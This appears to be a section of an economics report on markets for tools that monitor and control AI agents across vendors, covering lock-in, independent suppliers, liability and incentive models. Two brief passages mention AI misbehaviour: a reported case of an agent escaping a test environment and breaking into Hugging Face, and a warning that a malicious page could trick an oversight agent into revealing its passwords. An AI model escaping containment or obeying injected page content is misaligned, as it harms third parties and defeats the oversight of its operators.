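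Over time, an add-on can make the platform easier to replace. Netscape's browser made Windows more useful in the 1990s, but developers could also write programs for the browser instead of Windows. Those programs might have run on any operating system that had the browser. As Farrell and Weiser recount, US courts found that Microsoft saw this as a serious threat to its monopoly and campaigned to exclude the browser. An independent control plane could pose a similar threat to agent platforms. Once it holds the insurer's rules, identities and approvals for A, B and C, the insurer has less reason to care which platform runs a given agent.

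Controls that work across rival systems could also help new platforms enter the market. In a case about medical imaging equipment, the US Department of Justice objected to General Electric's restrictions on hospitals that serviced other hospitals' machines. Without those restrictions, a new maker of scanners might have relied on hospital staff for repairs instead of building its own repair business. A new agent platform could likewise rely on controls that its customers already had.

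Farrell and Weiser's remaining exception covers add-ons that people also use without the platform. Their example is a beach resort whose restaurant serves both overnight guests and day visitors. By including meals in the price of a room, the resort can take so much business from other restaurants that they close, and then earn more from the day visitors. The tactic depends on economies of scale or network effects in the add-on. Controls probably have economies of scale, because a connector to platform B costs about the same to build for ten customers as for ten thousand. The vendor of platform A could therefore bundle a control plane with its platform, leave independent suppliers with too few customers, and profit from overseeing agents on B and C. That gives the vendor a reason to supply controls that work on rival platforms and to keep others from supplying them.

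### Mixing and matching

Agent vendors often sell both platforms and controls, and one vendor may be better at platforms while another is better at controls. Economists study such markets with mix-and-match models. Farrell and Klemperer describe a simple one by Einhorn, in which a single customer needs one of each part and the seller with the lowest cost can charge just under the next-lowest seller's cost. The costs below are invented and are in units of $10,000 a year.

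| Vendor | Cost of platform | Cost of controls | Cost of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| B | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 7 |

Suppose at first that only A's and B's vendors exist. If their parts work together, the insurer buys the platform from A's vendor for 5 and the controls from B's vendor for 6. It pays 11, and each vendor earns 3. If the parts don't work together, the insurer has to buy both from one vendor. Each system costs its vendor 8, so competition drives the price down to 8 and neither vendor earns anything.

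Compatibility cuts the vendors' cost of serving the insurer from 8 to 5, yet the insurer pays 3 more. The vendors' profit therefore rises by 6, twice the cost saving, so they favour compatibility. The insurer would rather do without it because it pays more. Taken alone, this model suggests that vendors will open their platforms to one another's controls without prompting.

That changes once C's vendor enters the market. If all parts work together, A's vendor still makes the cheapest platform and B's the cheapest controls, but C's vendor makes both almost as cheaply. The insurer pays 3 for the platform and 4 for the controls, or 7 in total, and A's and B's vendors earn 1 each. If the parts don't work together, C's vendor wins the sale with a system that costs it 7, charges 8 and earns 1. Compatibility now saves the insurer 1 and raises the vendors' joint profit only from 1 to 2.

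A model with two firms can therefore be wrong about both how much vendors gain and what benefits the buyer. It also leaves out a vendor like C, which is second-best at each part but cheapest overall, and loses its entire profit if customers can mix parts from different vendors. Farrell and Klemperer note that with more than two firms, vendors may want either too much compatibility or too little. The two-firm result is a poor guide to the market for agent platforms, which has many vendors, including several whose main appeal is a complete package.

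There are other reasons to expect openness, however. Economides (1990), in *Variable Compatibility without Network Externalities*, modelled two firms that each sell two parts and can design them so that combining parts from both firms requires a costly adapter. When demand for all the combinations is similar, each firm independently chooses a design that needs no adapter. An expensive adapter would make customers more sensitive to the price of the parts, which would lower prices and profits.

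Vendors also gain less from cutting prices when their products work together. If A's vendor makes its controls cheaper, some of the customers it attracts will use them with platform B or C, and B's and C's vendors will gain those platform sales. All three vendors therefore have less reason to cut prices and more reason to favor compatibility. According to Farrell and Klemperer, this effect also holds with more than two sellers, though it weakens if sellers can discount bundles.

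Economides found two cases in which at least one firm doesn't want full compatibility. If few customers want systems that mix parts from both firms, both firms make their parts as incompatible as they can. If one firm's complete system is much more popular than every other combination, only the less popular firm wants full compatibility. Many companies already combine agent platforms, so weak demand for mixed systems is probably not the main obstacle, but a vendor with a very popular complete package could be an obstacle.

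### Connectors that run one way

An adapter in Economides's model serves both firms, but a real connector can give one vendor access to another's system without giving access in return. Farrell and Klemperer explain that each firm would like its own customers to have the benefits of compatibility with a rival's products, while denying those benefits to the rival's customers. For example, A's vendor could build connectors that list the agents on B and C and read their logs, but give B's and C's consoles little access to the agents on A.

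In the razor market, Gillette and its rivals each tried to make blades that fit the others' razors while keeping other makers' blades from fitting their own. The success of this strategy depends on whether rivals can block the connection. As Farrell and Simcoe recount, Atari developed a converter so its customers could play games written for Nintendo's console. Nintendo stopped it by asserting intellectual property rights based on an encryption chip in each game.

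A vendor of agent platforms can block some functions more easily than others. The insurer may be able to give A's console its own login to read logs on C, but halting an agent on C usually requires the cooperation of C's vendor. A one-way strategy is therefore likely to work better for monitoring rivals' agents than for stopping them.

Partial openness can also make a vendor's motives hard to judge. Intel spread the USB standard for connecting devices to computers, and Farrell and Simcoe cite one study in which this is an example of the ICE principle. According to another study, Intel used the later USB 2.0 version to gain an advantage. Intel let makers of devices such as printers connect to a component called the host controller, but delayed information about the link between that component and its own chipsets. The two studies focus on different decisions, so both could be right.

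### A control that adds to the cost of leaving

The vendor with 1,000 customers can earn more from a one-way tool than from portable controls. Suppose the tool also sells for $25,000 per customer and costs $5 million to develop. Customers put their rules for every platform into it, so leaving would cost each of them $20,000 more.

| Effect on the vendor | Portable controls | One-way tool |
|---|---|---|
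| Sales | +$25 million | +$25 million |
| Development | −$5 million | −$5 million |
| Profit from lock-in | up to −$40 million | up to +$20 million |
| Total | as low as −$20 million | up to +$40 million |

Connectors to many rival platforms might cost more than $5 million, since the vendor has to update them whenever a rival changes its product. But even if they cost $25 million, the vendor would still make $20 million from the tool.

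Customers who expect the new lock-in can bargain over it, including existing customers, who have not yet put their rules into the tool. If they demand the full $20,000 as a discount, they pay $5,000 each, and the vendor's total falls to $20 million. The vendor would still lose up to $20 million on the same customers with portable controls. If new customers won back all the profit from lock-in, the vendor would earn $20 million from either product, but if they won back any less, it would earn more from the one-way tool.

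The vendor could also make the tool portable by publishing its rule format and letting customers export its logs. Customers could then leave as easily as before they bought the tool, but the vendor would give up the $20 million from added lock-in. To make up for this, it would have to charge each customer up to $20,000 more, which would raise the same bargaining problems as any other attempt to charge customers for the freedom to leave.

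### An importer for a rival's setup

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, offers a current example of a one-way connector: it can import a customer's setup from Anthropic's Claude Code. OpenAI's *Migrate to Codex* says that Codex looks for an existing setup on the user's machine and in the open project, imports the items the user selects, and then checks for anything that still needs work. The items include instruction files, settings, skills (packaged instructions for particular tasks) and recent sessions. According to AgentPedia (2026), the version that OpenAI released on 21 July 2026 can also import from Cursor, another coding tool.

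The importer also covers some safety controls. Classmethod's *I tried importing Claude Code's settings and chat history using /import* lists hooks among the items the importer offers to transfer. Hooks are commands that a customer sets to run automatically at certain points in an agent's work, and a company can use them to enforce rules. In *Harness Engineering* (2026), Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues studied the source code of eleven coding agents and found that Codex had copied Claude Code's hook vocabulary word for word.

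Claude Code had no equivalent importer in August 2026, according to pkg.go.dev's *migrate* (2026), the documentation for a third-party tool that moves sessions between the two products. The tool uses OpenAI's importer to move sessions from Claude Code to Codex, but has to translate them itself in the other direction. So OpenAI has made it easier to switch to Codex, and Anthropic has not done the same for Claude Code. The third-party tool works in both directions, so this difference isn't evidence that either company is blocking the other.

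One-way importers can create portability if enough vendors build them. Barbaste and colleagues found that two other coding agents could read parts of a Claude Code setup. OpenHands reads its plugin format, and OpenCode looks for skills in its folders. Each vendor was trying to win customers from another, so none had to make it easier for its own customers to leave.

The method works well for coding agents because much of their setup is in files on the customer's machine, which any program with the customer's permission can read. A business platform is more likely to keep rules, approval records and agent identities on the vendor's servers. An importer for that data would depend on what the vendor chose to export, and the vendor could stop it much as Nintendo stopped Atari.

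### Reach without portability

This view predicts that business platform vendors will sell control planes that cover rivals' agents, because customers will pay for them and find it harder to leave once they depend on them. It also predicts that these vendors will keep rules, joined logs and agent identities in forms that are difficult to move to another supplier. The view that vendors hold back controls also predicts poor portability, but under that view vendors have no strong reason to cover rivals' agents.

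A large vendor has more existing customers to sell a control plane to, and more to lose if a rival's console can direct its agents. A small vendor has more reason to admit outside consoles, since companies may avoid a platform that their main console can't supervise. The large vendors' consoles should therefore reach the most rival systems, while their own platforms should be the hardest for outside consoles to control.

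Control planes such as Microsoft's Agent 365 provide a way to test these predictions. Evidence against the predictions would include a large vendor letting rivals' consoles monitor and stop its agents as fully as its own console can, or letting customers export their rules in a format that a competitor's product could run.

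## The view that independent suppliers will fill the gap

A monitoring firm that sells no agent platform loses nothing when the insurer moves its payment agent from C to A, because it can sell the insurer the same control before and after the move. If platform vendors hold such controls back, firms like this one have an opportunity to sell them, and today's gap may exist only because the market is young.

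AI agents that supervise other agents, which Gartner calls "guardian agents", are new products. In February 2026, Gartner found that companies were using them mainly in prototypes and pilots, according to an article in The Hacker News (2026) by Orchid Security, which sells identity controls for agents. But sellers are arriving quickly. *AI Security Startups Map* (2025), a directory maintained by the security vendor Prompt Security, listed 457 AI security vendors in October 2026, though many of them don't supervise agents across platforms.

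### Six connectors instead of thirty

A control needs a connector to every outside platform it covers. If the vendors of six platforms each build connectors to the other five, they build 6 × 5 = 30 in total, while one independent supplier needs six. With *n* platforms, the vendors need *n*(*n* − 1) connectors and the independent supplier needs *n*. Adding a seventh platform would require 12 more connectors from the vendors and one more from the independent supplier.

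An independent supplier's advantage over platform vendors is that it can spread the cost of connectors over more customers. With six platforms, the independent needs six connectors, while each vendor needs only five to reach its rivals. Suppose 3,000 companies each want one cross-platform control, and keeping each connector working as the platforms change costs $1 million a year. If the six vendors share these customers, their 30 connectors cost $10,000 per customer a year. A single independent that served everyone would spend $2,000 per customer. But five independents would also need 30 connectors between them, and the saving would disappear.

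The cost advantage therefore depends on a few suppliers winning most of the market, which has not happened yet. According to Airia (2026), the research firm Forrester profiled 33 vendors of agent control planes, including Airia, in its 2026 survey. Some firms have a head start because they built connectors for another purpose. Boomi, which sells software for linking companies' systems, launched a control plane in September 2026. LeMagIT's *Boomi lance lui aussi sa couche de contrôle des agents IA* (2026) describes it as a mix of existing functions and others still in development.

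### What independence is worth

The platform vendor with 1,000 customers had reason to turn down $20 million in profit on portable controls to protect what it earned from lock-in. An independent supplier has no platform customers to lose, so if it can get the necessary access, it can build the same product and keep the $20 million.

Buyers may also pay more for a control whose maker has no agents of its own to defend. After the double windscreen payment, the insurer will want to know whether the agent on A, B or C should have caught the repeated claim. If A's vendor sells the console used to investigate, it has a reason to blame B or C. Fiddler AI's *Fiddler Named in Forrester's Agentic Control Plane Solutions Landscape, Q2 2026* argues that a vendor can't impartially govern its own agents, let alone a competitor's. Fiddler sells an independent alternative, but the conflict of interest it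 describes is real.

That conflict may still cost the insurer little. Suppose faults cost the insurer $240,000 a year, agents on A cause a third of that cost, and the console from A's vendor misses the faults behind a quarter of A's share. An independent control that caught those faults in time would save the insurer $20,000 a year. If the vendor's console were $25,000 a year cheaper and otherwise as good, the insurer should buy it. The vendor also has some reason to find its own agents' faults, since customers may leave if they suffer too many.

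Forrester's *Announcing Our Evaluation Of The Agent Control Plane Market* argues on more technical grounds that oversight has to sit outside the system that runs the agents, so that it still works when that system misbehaves. Its examples include Airbnb, where separate guardrails halt an experiment if its results drift too far, and JPMorgan, where a risk function checks AI models independently of the teams that build them. Both companies do this checking themselves, so the examples support separating the check from the team it covers, which doesn't require an independent supplier. A platform vendor could also meet the technical requirement by running its console on separate infrastructure, but it would still have a conflict of interest.

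### What analysts forecast

Forrester and Gartner both expect a market for controls that work across vendors. Both firms sell research and advice to technology buyers and vendors, so a new product category brings them business. Vendors also use the firms' reports as advertising. For example, AgilePoint gives away copies of Gartner's guide, and WSO2 gives away copies of Forrester's market survey.

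In December 2025, Forrester said that agent control planes existed mostly inside individual vendors' ecosystems, and it expected a clearer market with distinct products within 12 to 24 months. Forrester's *Agent Control Planes Still Need A Robust Standards Stack* (2026) called vendor-neutral control planes "inevitable". It reported a February poll of 47 technology vendors, in which 79% recognised control planes as a distinct product category and 92% had a named manager or team working on them. Only 40% reported that customers were explicitly asking for one. That figure is the most relevant to future sales, and vendors have reason to overstate it.

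Forrester has since published a definition of the category and a list of 33 vendors, so part of the forecast has come true, though partly through Forrester's own work. The technical part is harder. Forrester found no mature standard for carrying an agent's identity and permissions from one system to another, and no common format for orders such as "revoke this agent's access to a tool", so companies have to build those links by hand.

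Gartner's forecasts for guardian agents have fallen. Gartner's *Guardian Agents will Capture 10-15% of the Agentic AI Market by 2030* (2025) gave that range as a minimum. By early 2026, Gartner estimated that guardian agents made up less than 1% of companies' spending on agents and would reach 5% to 7% by 2028, according to IT Brew's *Guardian agents are here and ready to disrupt the market* (2026). An unofficial summary, ai-era.pages.dev's *Gartner Market Guide for Guardian Agents (Feb 2026)*, gives a 2030 forecast of at least 6% of the market, or more than $3 billion.

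None of these percentages is a forecast for independent suppliers. According to the summary, Gartner's example vendors include Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce, so the market could reach $3 billion with independents earning little of it. Gartner expects independent guardian agents to overtake those built into platforms eventually, but the summary gives no date.

Independent suppliers can close the gap only if they have access to every platform and enough companies pay for their products. Those products must also survive competition from the native controls that platform vendors bundle, and the suppliers must stay independent in practice even after another company buys them.

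### Access to every platform

A control that can't reach one of six platforms misses a third of the pairs between which a fault can pass. Six platforms form 15 pairs, and the five it reaches form only 10.

A connection may also support only some functions. Frontier's *Your AI Policy Can't Stop an Agent* (2026), an analyst firm's review of 23 products, warns that a product can list AI systems across a whole company yet control only some of them. According to the article in The Hacker News, what a product can monitor and control depends on its design. Standalone products that collect logs can monitor a lot of activity but often can't intervene. Gateways can block an action, but only if the agent's traffic passes through them. Modules inside a platform can act quickly but usually govern only that platform.

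### Connectors that agents improvise

Where a vendor offers no suitable interface, an AI agent might work without one. In *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, Marro and Torr (2026) argue that agents can connect almost any two digital services. They can translate between data formats and operate a website as a person would, by reading the page, clicking buttons and filling in forms. Marro and Torr cite results on WebArena, a test of tasks on realistic websites, where the best score rose from about 9% in 2023 to 72% in January 2026, compared with 78% for people. Agents have probably improved since.

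The insurer could give such an agent a login to C's administration page. The agent could copy the list of C's agents each morning, download their logs, match them to the records on A and B, and press the pause button if something looked wrong. C's vendor would not have to build anything for outside consoles.

But an agent that uses C's pages can do only what a person could do there. If the pages have no setting that holds each payment until an outside check approves it, the agent can't add one. It can pause the paying agent after seeing a suspicious log entry, but the second payment may already have gone out. Improvised connectors therefore work best for inventory and telemetry. They can stop an agent where a person could, but they enforce rules poorly at the moment of payment.

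They can also fail without anyone noticing. Marro and Torr warn that agents may invent a match between two fields or leave out an important one, and that a small change to a page can break a connection in ways that are hard to trace. If C's vendor renamed a column, the insurer's agent might read the claim date as the payment date and miss repeated claims for weeks. A conventional connector can make this mistake too, but its code is fixed and easier to test.

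The agent is also a security risk, because a malicious page could trick it into giving away its passwords. Its administrator logins to every platform would make it an attractive target. Marro and Torr propose signed documents that set out what each agent may do, a check before every action, and an automatic way to halt or reverse mistakes. They regard making the checks fast, with few false alarms, as the main technical difficulty. The insurer would thus need a second set of controls for its oversight agent. IT Brew reports that Gartner similarly recommends real-time monitoring and tamper-proof logs for guardian agents.

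Platform vendors can also resist by using terms of service or technical barriers to restrict automated access. An insurer that depends on C to pay its claims is unlikely to risk its account by breaking those terms.

Even if improvised connectors become reliable, they will help independents only up to a point. They make it harder for a vendor to keep others out, but anyone can build them cheaply. The difference between 30 connectors and six would then matter little, and the insurer might build its own control. Marro and Torr add that lock-in could move to whichever company supplies the agents that do the connecting.

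### Demand and bundled controls

Some regulated companies already buy independent controls. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *AI Governance in Regulated Industry*, the payments company MoonPay uses a control plane from the supplier Speakeasy that covers more than 60,000 agent sessions and over 200 servers that connect agents to tools and data. This account comes from MoonPay and Speakeasy themselves, and a payments company has stronger reasons than most to keep an audit trail.

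Ten agent-security startups have raised $3.6 billion, according to Software Strategies Blog (2026), but about three-quarters of it went to two of them, Cyera and Saviynt. The market for controls can also grow without taking a larger share of budgets. GlobalData, whose forecast Dunlap cites, expects companies to spend $45.4 billion on AI agents in 2029. If 1% of that went to controls, independents and platform vendors would share $454 million.

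An independent supplier's customers already have native controls, so they will pay only for what its product adds. Suppose full oversight of three platforms is worth $60,000 a year to the insurer, and the platforms' included native controls already provide $45,000 of that. The insurer will pay an independent at most $15,000 a year, even if its product also does everything the native controls do. That $15,000 may be the value of catching faults that pass between platforms, but it has to cover the independent's whole cost of serving the insurer.

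Independent suppliers also face platform vendors that want the cross-vendor role for themselves. Frontier's *ServiceNow's AI Alliance Makes Governance a Control-Plane Decision* (2026) describes an 11-member alliance that the business software maker ServiceNow formed around its control plane. The members include OpenAI and Amazon's cloud business. Such an alliance may get access that a small independent supplier would have to negotiate platform by platform.

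### After an acquisition

In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was buying Promptfoo, a maker of security-testing tools for AI systems, and would build Promptfoo's technology into its own agent platform. More than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies used Promptfoo, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI to acquire AI security platform Promptfoo*. Promptfoo said it would remain open source and keep supporting a range of AI providers, as TechInformed's *OpenAI moves to bring Promptfoo into Frontier* reports. Open-source code gives users some protection, because others can continue developing it if OpenAI stops, but it doesn't guarantee that new features will work equally well with rivals' systems.

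Other platform vendors have made similar purchases. Constellation Research's *How to avoid vendor lock-in in the AI age* advises companies to build a neutral control layer and notes that Anthropic bought one neutral option, Humanloop, and Salesforce bought another, Informatica.

However, many of the companies buying independent suppliers are security or monitoring companies, which have less reason to favour one agent platform. Forrester's *Securing AI’s M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* lists Palo Alto Networks' purchase of Protect AI and CrowdStrike's of Pangea. Whiting's *Dynatrace Boosts Its AI Observability Portfolio With Arize Acquisition* (2026) reports that Dynatrace, a monitoring company, agreed to pay $915 million for Arize, which monitors and evaluates agents. Such deals can even help, because they give a specialist more customers over whom to spread the cost of its connectors.

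But a platform vendor may be willing to pay more for an independent supplier than a monitoring company would. Suppose the independent could earn $20 million by selling portable controls to the platform vendor's 1,000 customers. A monitoring company would pay up to $20 million for that business. The platform vendor could pay up to $60 million, because ending portability would also protect up to $40 million of its lock-in profit. The purchase would be profitable only if no other independent could take the acquired firm's place. Today there are so many suppliers that one probably could. If the market shrinks to a few, as it must for the cost advantage to exist, buying one becomes more worthwhile.

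### An independent supplier with customers to keep

A successful independent supplier would have its own installed base, so it would have the same reason as a platform vendor to make rules and joined logs hard to move. Customers could find it even harder to leave than a platform vendor, because it would hold their rules for every platform they use.

The insurer would still benefit, because it could move its payment agent from C to A and keep most of its rules and history. The vendor of a poor agent platform could no longer rely on the cost of rebuilding controls to keep customers. But the insurer would be locked in to the independent supplier, which would affect the price and quality of its oversight. If the supplier raised its prices too far, the insurer could fall back on native controls, but it would lose its view across platforms.

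As with platform vendors, portability is easiest to get from an independent supplier while it has few locked-in customers to lose and many new ones to win. Constellation Research advises companies not to let one vendor control identity, monitoring, governance and several other layers at once without a good business reason. Splitting these functions among suppliers limits what any one of them can withhold, but the insurer must then connect its controls to one another as well as to its agents.

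## The view that weak accountability leaves oversight short whoever sells it

Competition among sellers can push the price of a control down to what it costs to provide, but no lower. In an earlier example, a control that joined the insurer's three platforms cost $100,000 a year, saved the insurer $60,000 and saved outsiders $70,000. Even if a dozen independent suppliers offered it at cost, the insurer wouldn't buy it. On this view, oversight falls short because the companies that could prevent a fault don't bear enough of the harm, and adding sellers doesn't change that.

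### Harm to people outside the contract

The double windscreen payment costs the insurer money, so it has good reason to prevent a repeat. Other faults hurt people who had no say in the insurer's choice of controls. Suppose one of its customers knocks over a cyclist, who claims for minor injuries. The agent on A passes on the claim correctly. The agent on B files it under another claimant with the same name, and the agent on C sends that person the payment, along with a statement showing the cyclist's address and medical details. Paying the cyclist afterwards would not undo the disclosure.

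Some outsiders have even less connection to the agent. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world* mentions OpenAI's reported disclosure that one of its agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, another company's AI platform.

The cyclist has no contract with the insurer or its vendors. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that such an outsider has to rely on the common law, which may not provide a remedy. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group on how English law applies to new technology, considered such cases in July 2026. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the Taskforce expects negligence law to decide many of them, so the claimant must show that somebody was careless. If nobody was, then outside a narrow set of product cases "the risk of harm lies where it falls", and the cyclist would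 bear it.

The Taskforce still concluded that English law can generally deal with harm from AI, and it thought careless users of AI were among those more likely to be liable. If the insurer expects to pay at least $40,000 of the outsiders' $70,000, the control is worth at least $100,000 to it and it buys. So this view depends on how often outsiders' claims fail or are never made. A cyclist who never hears about the disclosure won't claim, and neither will someone whose loss is smaller than a lawyer's fee.

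### Faults between two systems

In the cyclist's case, A's vendor can point out that its agent passed on the right details. B's vendor can say that the names matched, and C's vendor can say that its agent paid the person on the file. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) makes the general point that a risk can come from the interaction of several suppliers' technologies, without any one supplier's decision causing it. It adds that the risk may not appear until a customer uses the system.

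The customer's own settings also make responsibility harder to assign. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 widely used agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They describe an agent built on a business platform as a joint product of the platform and the customer, neither of which fully controls or sees the other's part. They also found no public information for two-thirds of the safety details they looked for on such platforms, so outsiders have little information to help them investigate a failure.

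A data theft in August 2025 shows how such disputes begin, although it was an attack, not an accidental fault. Drift, an AI chat agent sold by Salesloft, connected to companies' customer records on Salesforce, and attackers used access tokens from that connection to copy the records. Salesforce told IT Brew (2025) that the problem did not stem from a vulnerability in its core platform, and Google, whose security team investigated the theft, agreed. Security Boulevard's *Salesforce Faces Lawsuits Over Compromises of Third-Party Apps* (2025) reports that people affected by thefts of this kind sued Salesforce and several of its corporate customers, including two insurers, arguing that Salesforce should have had better security around its platform. Both sides could be right, since a vendor's platform can have no flaw of its own while the vendor does too little to monitor what connected apps take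 from it.

Under English law, if several parties each breach a duty of care and together cause one harm, a court may hold one of them liable for having "materially contributed" to it, even if that party's breach was neither necessary nor sufficient to cause it. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the Taskforce saw no reason in principle why this couldn't apply to AI. But each party must have breached a duty, and the vendors of A, B and C may all have met theirs. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that showing some harm was foreseeable can help establish a duty of care without settling how to divide the fault. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, the Taskforce also left open how contracts and negligence interact when a case involves several agents.

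Even a complete, joined log may not identify the agent at fault. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) tested eight automated methods on 1,228 failed runs by teams of agents. Each method had to find the earliest step that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed, and the agent that took it. On average, the best method identified the right agent 66.8% of the time and the right step 57.6% of the time. It found the right step in 31% and 54% of runs in the two test sets with natural failures, and in 57% to 81% of runs in the three sets with errors planted by researchers. Real disputes involve natural failures, so the averages are probably too optimistic.

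Failures are even harder to locate in long runs. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), the best of six AI models found the exact step in only 26.8% of long software engineering runs, though newer models may do better. Human investigators can spend weeks on an expensive case, but they are unlikely to do so for one cyclist's medical details.

Blaming the earliest error is also only a convention. In the windscreen case, the agent on A could have flagged the second email, the agent on B could have matched the two claims, and the agent on C could have compared the payments. If each omission counts as an error, under this rule the blame falls on A's agent because it acted first, even if B's vendor could have caught the duplicate most cheaply.

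### Safety as a shared effort

When several companies can each help prevent a fault, each may leave the work to the others. Varian shows in *System Reliability and Free Riding* that the result depends on how their efforts combine, and he distinguishes three cases.

- Total effort: reliability depends on the sum of everyone's efforts. If the three vendors all test the connections between their platforms, an hour of testing by any of them finds more faults.
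- Weakest link: reliability depends on the smallest effort. The insurer's inventory and joined log are only as complete as the worst platform's contribution.
- Best shot: reliability depends on the largest effort. One good check for duplicates can stop the second windscreen payment, however poor the checks on the other two platforms are.

Let *v* be what a working system is worth to a company, *c* the cost of a unit of its effort, and *P* the probability that the system works. The company adds effort until *v* times the increase in *P* from one more unit equals *c*. It ignores what that increase is worth to everyone else.

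As an invented example, suppose a unit of effort costs each vendor $20,000, and a combined effort of *F*, between 0 and 1, prevents a share 1 − (1 − *F*)² of faults. Preventing all faults is worth $40,000 to A's vendor, $20,000 to B's, $12,500 to C's, and $127,500 to the insurer and outsiders. A vendor acting alone would stop at an effort of 1 − *c*/(2*v*), where *c* is the cost of a unit of effort and *v* is what preventing all faults is worth to that vendor. This is 0.75 for A's vendor, 0.5 for B's and 0.2 for C's.

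| Case | What the vendors do | Faults prevented | Best for everyone | Faults prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | A's vendor supplies 0.75, the others nothing | 94% | 0.95 in total | over 99% |
| Weakest link | All three stop at 0.2 | 36% | 0.85 each | 98% |

In the weakest-link case, A's and B's vendors would be willing to do more, but their extra effort would achieve nothing while C's vendor stays at 0.2. A shared level of 0.2 is therefore the best outcome the vendors can reach on their own. They could also settle at any lower level, since none gains by doing more than the least careful vendor.

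Varian treats the best-shot case like total effort, with one company doing all the work, but with these figures that company could be B's vendor. If B's vendor already supplies a check at 0.5, which prevents 75% of faults, a better one would cost A's vendor $15,000 and gain it only $7,500, so a mediocre check can keep a good one from being built.

Independent suppliers can therefore help much more with some functions than with others. One could sell the insurer an excellent duplicate check, and that might be enough. But a console, however good, can't join records that platform C never made or list agents that C doesn't disclose. The case for lasting undersupply is strongest for inventory, identity and telemetry, where every platform has to contribute.

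Varian finds that when companies' costs differ, a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as more companies join, because the highest cost in a larger group tends to be higher. An insurer that adds a fourth platform takes that risk. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) shows that adding checkers can also make a system less reliable, because each may rely on the others. This probably applies more to the people who review alerts than to software, which runs its checks however many other checkers there are.

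Varian finds that if all the companies in a weakest-link system are identical, they choose the level that is best for them as a group. Three vendors that each valued prevention at $40,000 would all choose 0.75. But if the insurer and outsiders had another $80,000 at stake, the best level would be 0.85, so vendors that ignored harm to others would still fall short.

Timing can also reduce effort, because vendors often decide what their platforms will check before anyone else decides what to add. In the total-effort case, suppose A's vendor commits to doing nothing, and the other two then choose at the same time. B's vendor now supplies 0.5, and the share of faults prevented falls from 94% to 75%. A's vendor gains $30,000 without spending anything, compared with $22,500 after costs if it does the work.

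The right liability rule also differs between cases. In the total-effort case, Varian would make the company that can prevent failures at the lowest cost pay for the other parties' losses. In the weakest-link case, a court has to set a standard of care and charge any company that falls below it. This would ease the problem of tracing faults, because the court could compare each vendor's logs with the standard without having to identify the decisive step. But the court would first need a standard for what an agent platform must record and disclose.

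### A vendor that stops at the minimum

A vendor may provide no more than the required minimum. Burnat and Davidson (2026) show why in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, using a three-step model with one vendor and one buyer.

1. The vendor chooses auditability *t*, which is how far others can examine its system, and mitigation *e*, which is work that actually reduces harm. Both cost money, and the cost rises with the square of the amount.
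2. The buyer sees both choices and buys only if *t* reaches a required minimum. It then chooses how much to monitor, *m*.
3. Harm occurs with probability *q* = θ − *e*, where θ is the risk without mitigation. If harm occurs, usable evidence of it appears with probability *p* = 1 − exp(−α*t* − β*m*). Auditability and monitoring both make evidence more likely, and α and β measure how strongly.

The vendor expects to pay a penalty of λ*F* × *q* × (*p* + Δ), where λ*F* is the scale of the penalty and Δ is the additional exposure from independent audits, which the vendor can't limit.

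Evidence also helps the buyer recover some of its loss. A buyer that can leave freely recovers a fraction δ. A switching cost *s* makes the buyer's threat to leave less believable and cuts this fraction to δ/(1 + *s*), which is half of δ at *s* = 1 and a tenth at *s* = 9. Because a locked-in buyer would recover less, it spends less on looking for evidence.

The vendor secures the sale by meeting the minimum for auditability. Going further would cost money and produce more evidence, which would make penalties more likely even though the buyer would monitor a little less in response. So the vendor stops exactly at the minimum. Burnat and Davidson call this "proxy compliance" if the vendor also does less mitigation than would be best for society.

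The vendor adds mitigation until the cost of a little more equals the penalties it avoids:

*e* = (λ*F*/*k*) × (*H* + Δ), where *H* = 1 − exp(−α*t* − β*m*)/(1 + β*m*)

*k* sets the cost of mitigation. *H* is somewhat larger than *p* because the buyer monitors less when harm is less likely, which gives the vendor a second benefit from mitigation.

In Burnat and Davidson's example, the risk without mitigation is 0.6, the required auditability is 0.2, and all other parameters except *s* and Δ equal 1. The best level of mitigation is 0.6, which removes all the harm.

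| Setting | Monitoring | Mitigation | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s* = 9, no independent audit | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| *s* = 1, no independent audit | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| *s* = 1, strong independent audit (Δ = 1) | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

The vendor is equally auditable in all three settings, so a buyer who looked only at the paperwork would see no difference between them.

### Why audits do more than portability

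Cutting the switching cost from 9 to 1 reduces expected harm by 27%, but only because the buyer monitors more. Its monitoring rises from 0.03 to 0.10, which raises the chance of evidence from 21% to 26%, and the vendor responds by mitigating more. If any of these effects is weak, portability achieves little. Even with a switching cost of zero (*s* = 0), the same equations give mitigation of about 0.39 and expected harm of about 0.21.

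If the vendor removes all the harm, the buyer has nothing to monitor, so the switching cost *s* no longer matters. Full mitigation needs a vendor exposure of 0.6, and the required auditability contributes 1 − exp(−0.2) = 0.18. Independent audits add to exposure directly, so an audit level of 0.42 supplies the rest whether *s* is 1, 9 or 900.

Burnat and Davidson therefore call audit rights the strongest single measure in their model. But Δ has no natural unit, so no one can use the model to work out how much an audit of 0.42 would cost. They also warn that an audit done for appearances adds little to Δ.

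The example assumes that the buyer bears all of the harm. Suppose instead that it bears a fifth and outsiders bear the rest. With *s* = 1, it would then monitor no more than the buyer that bore all of the harm did with *s* = 9. Expected harm would again be 0.37, so the whole gain from portability would be lost.

The model supports this view less well on the effect of more sellers. Competition would enter the model as a lower monitoring cost. If monitoring cost a tenth as much, expected harm at *s* = 9 would fall from 0.37 to about 0.21, and at a hundredth of the cost it would fall to about 0.05. Willing sellers could then remove most of the harm without an independent audit.

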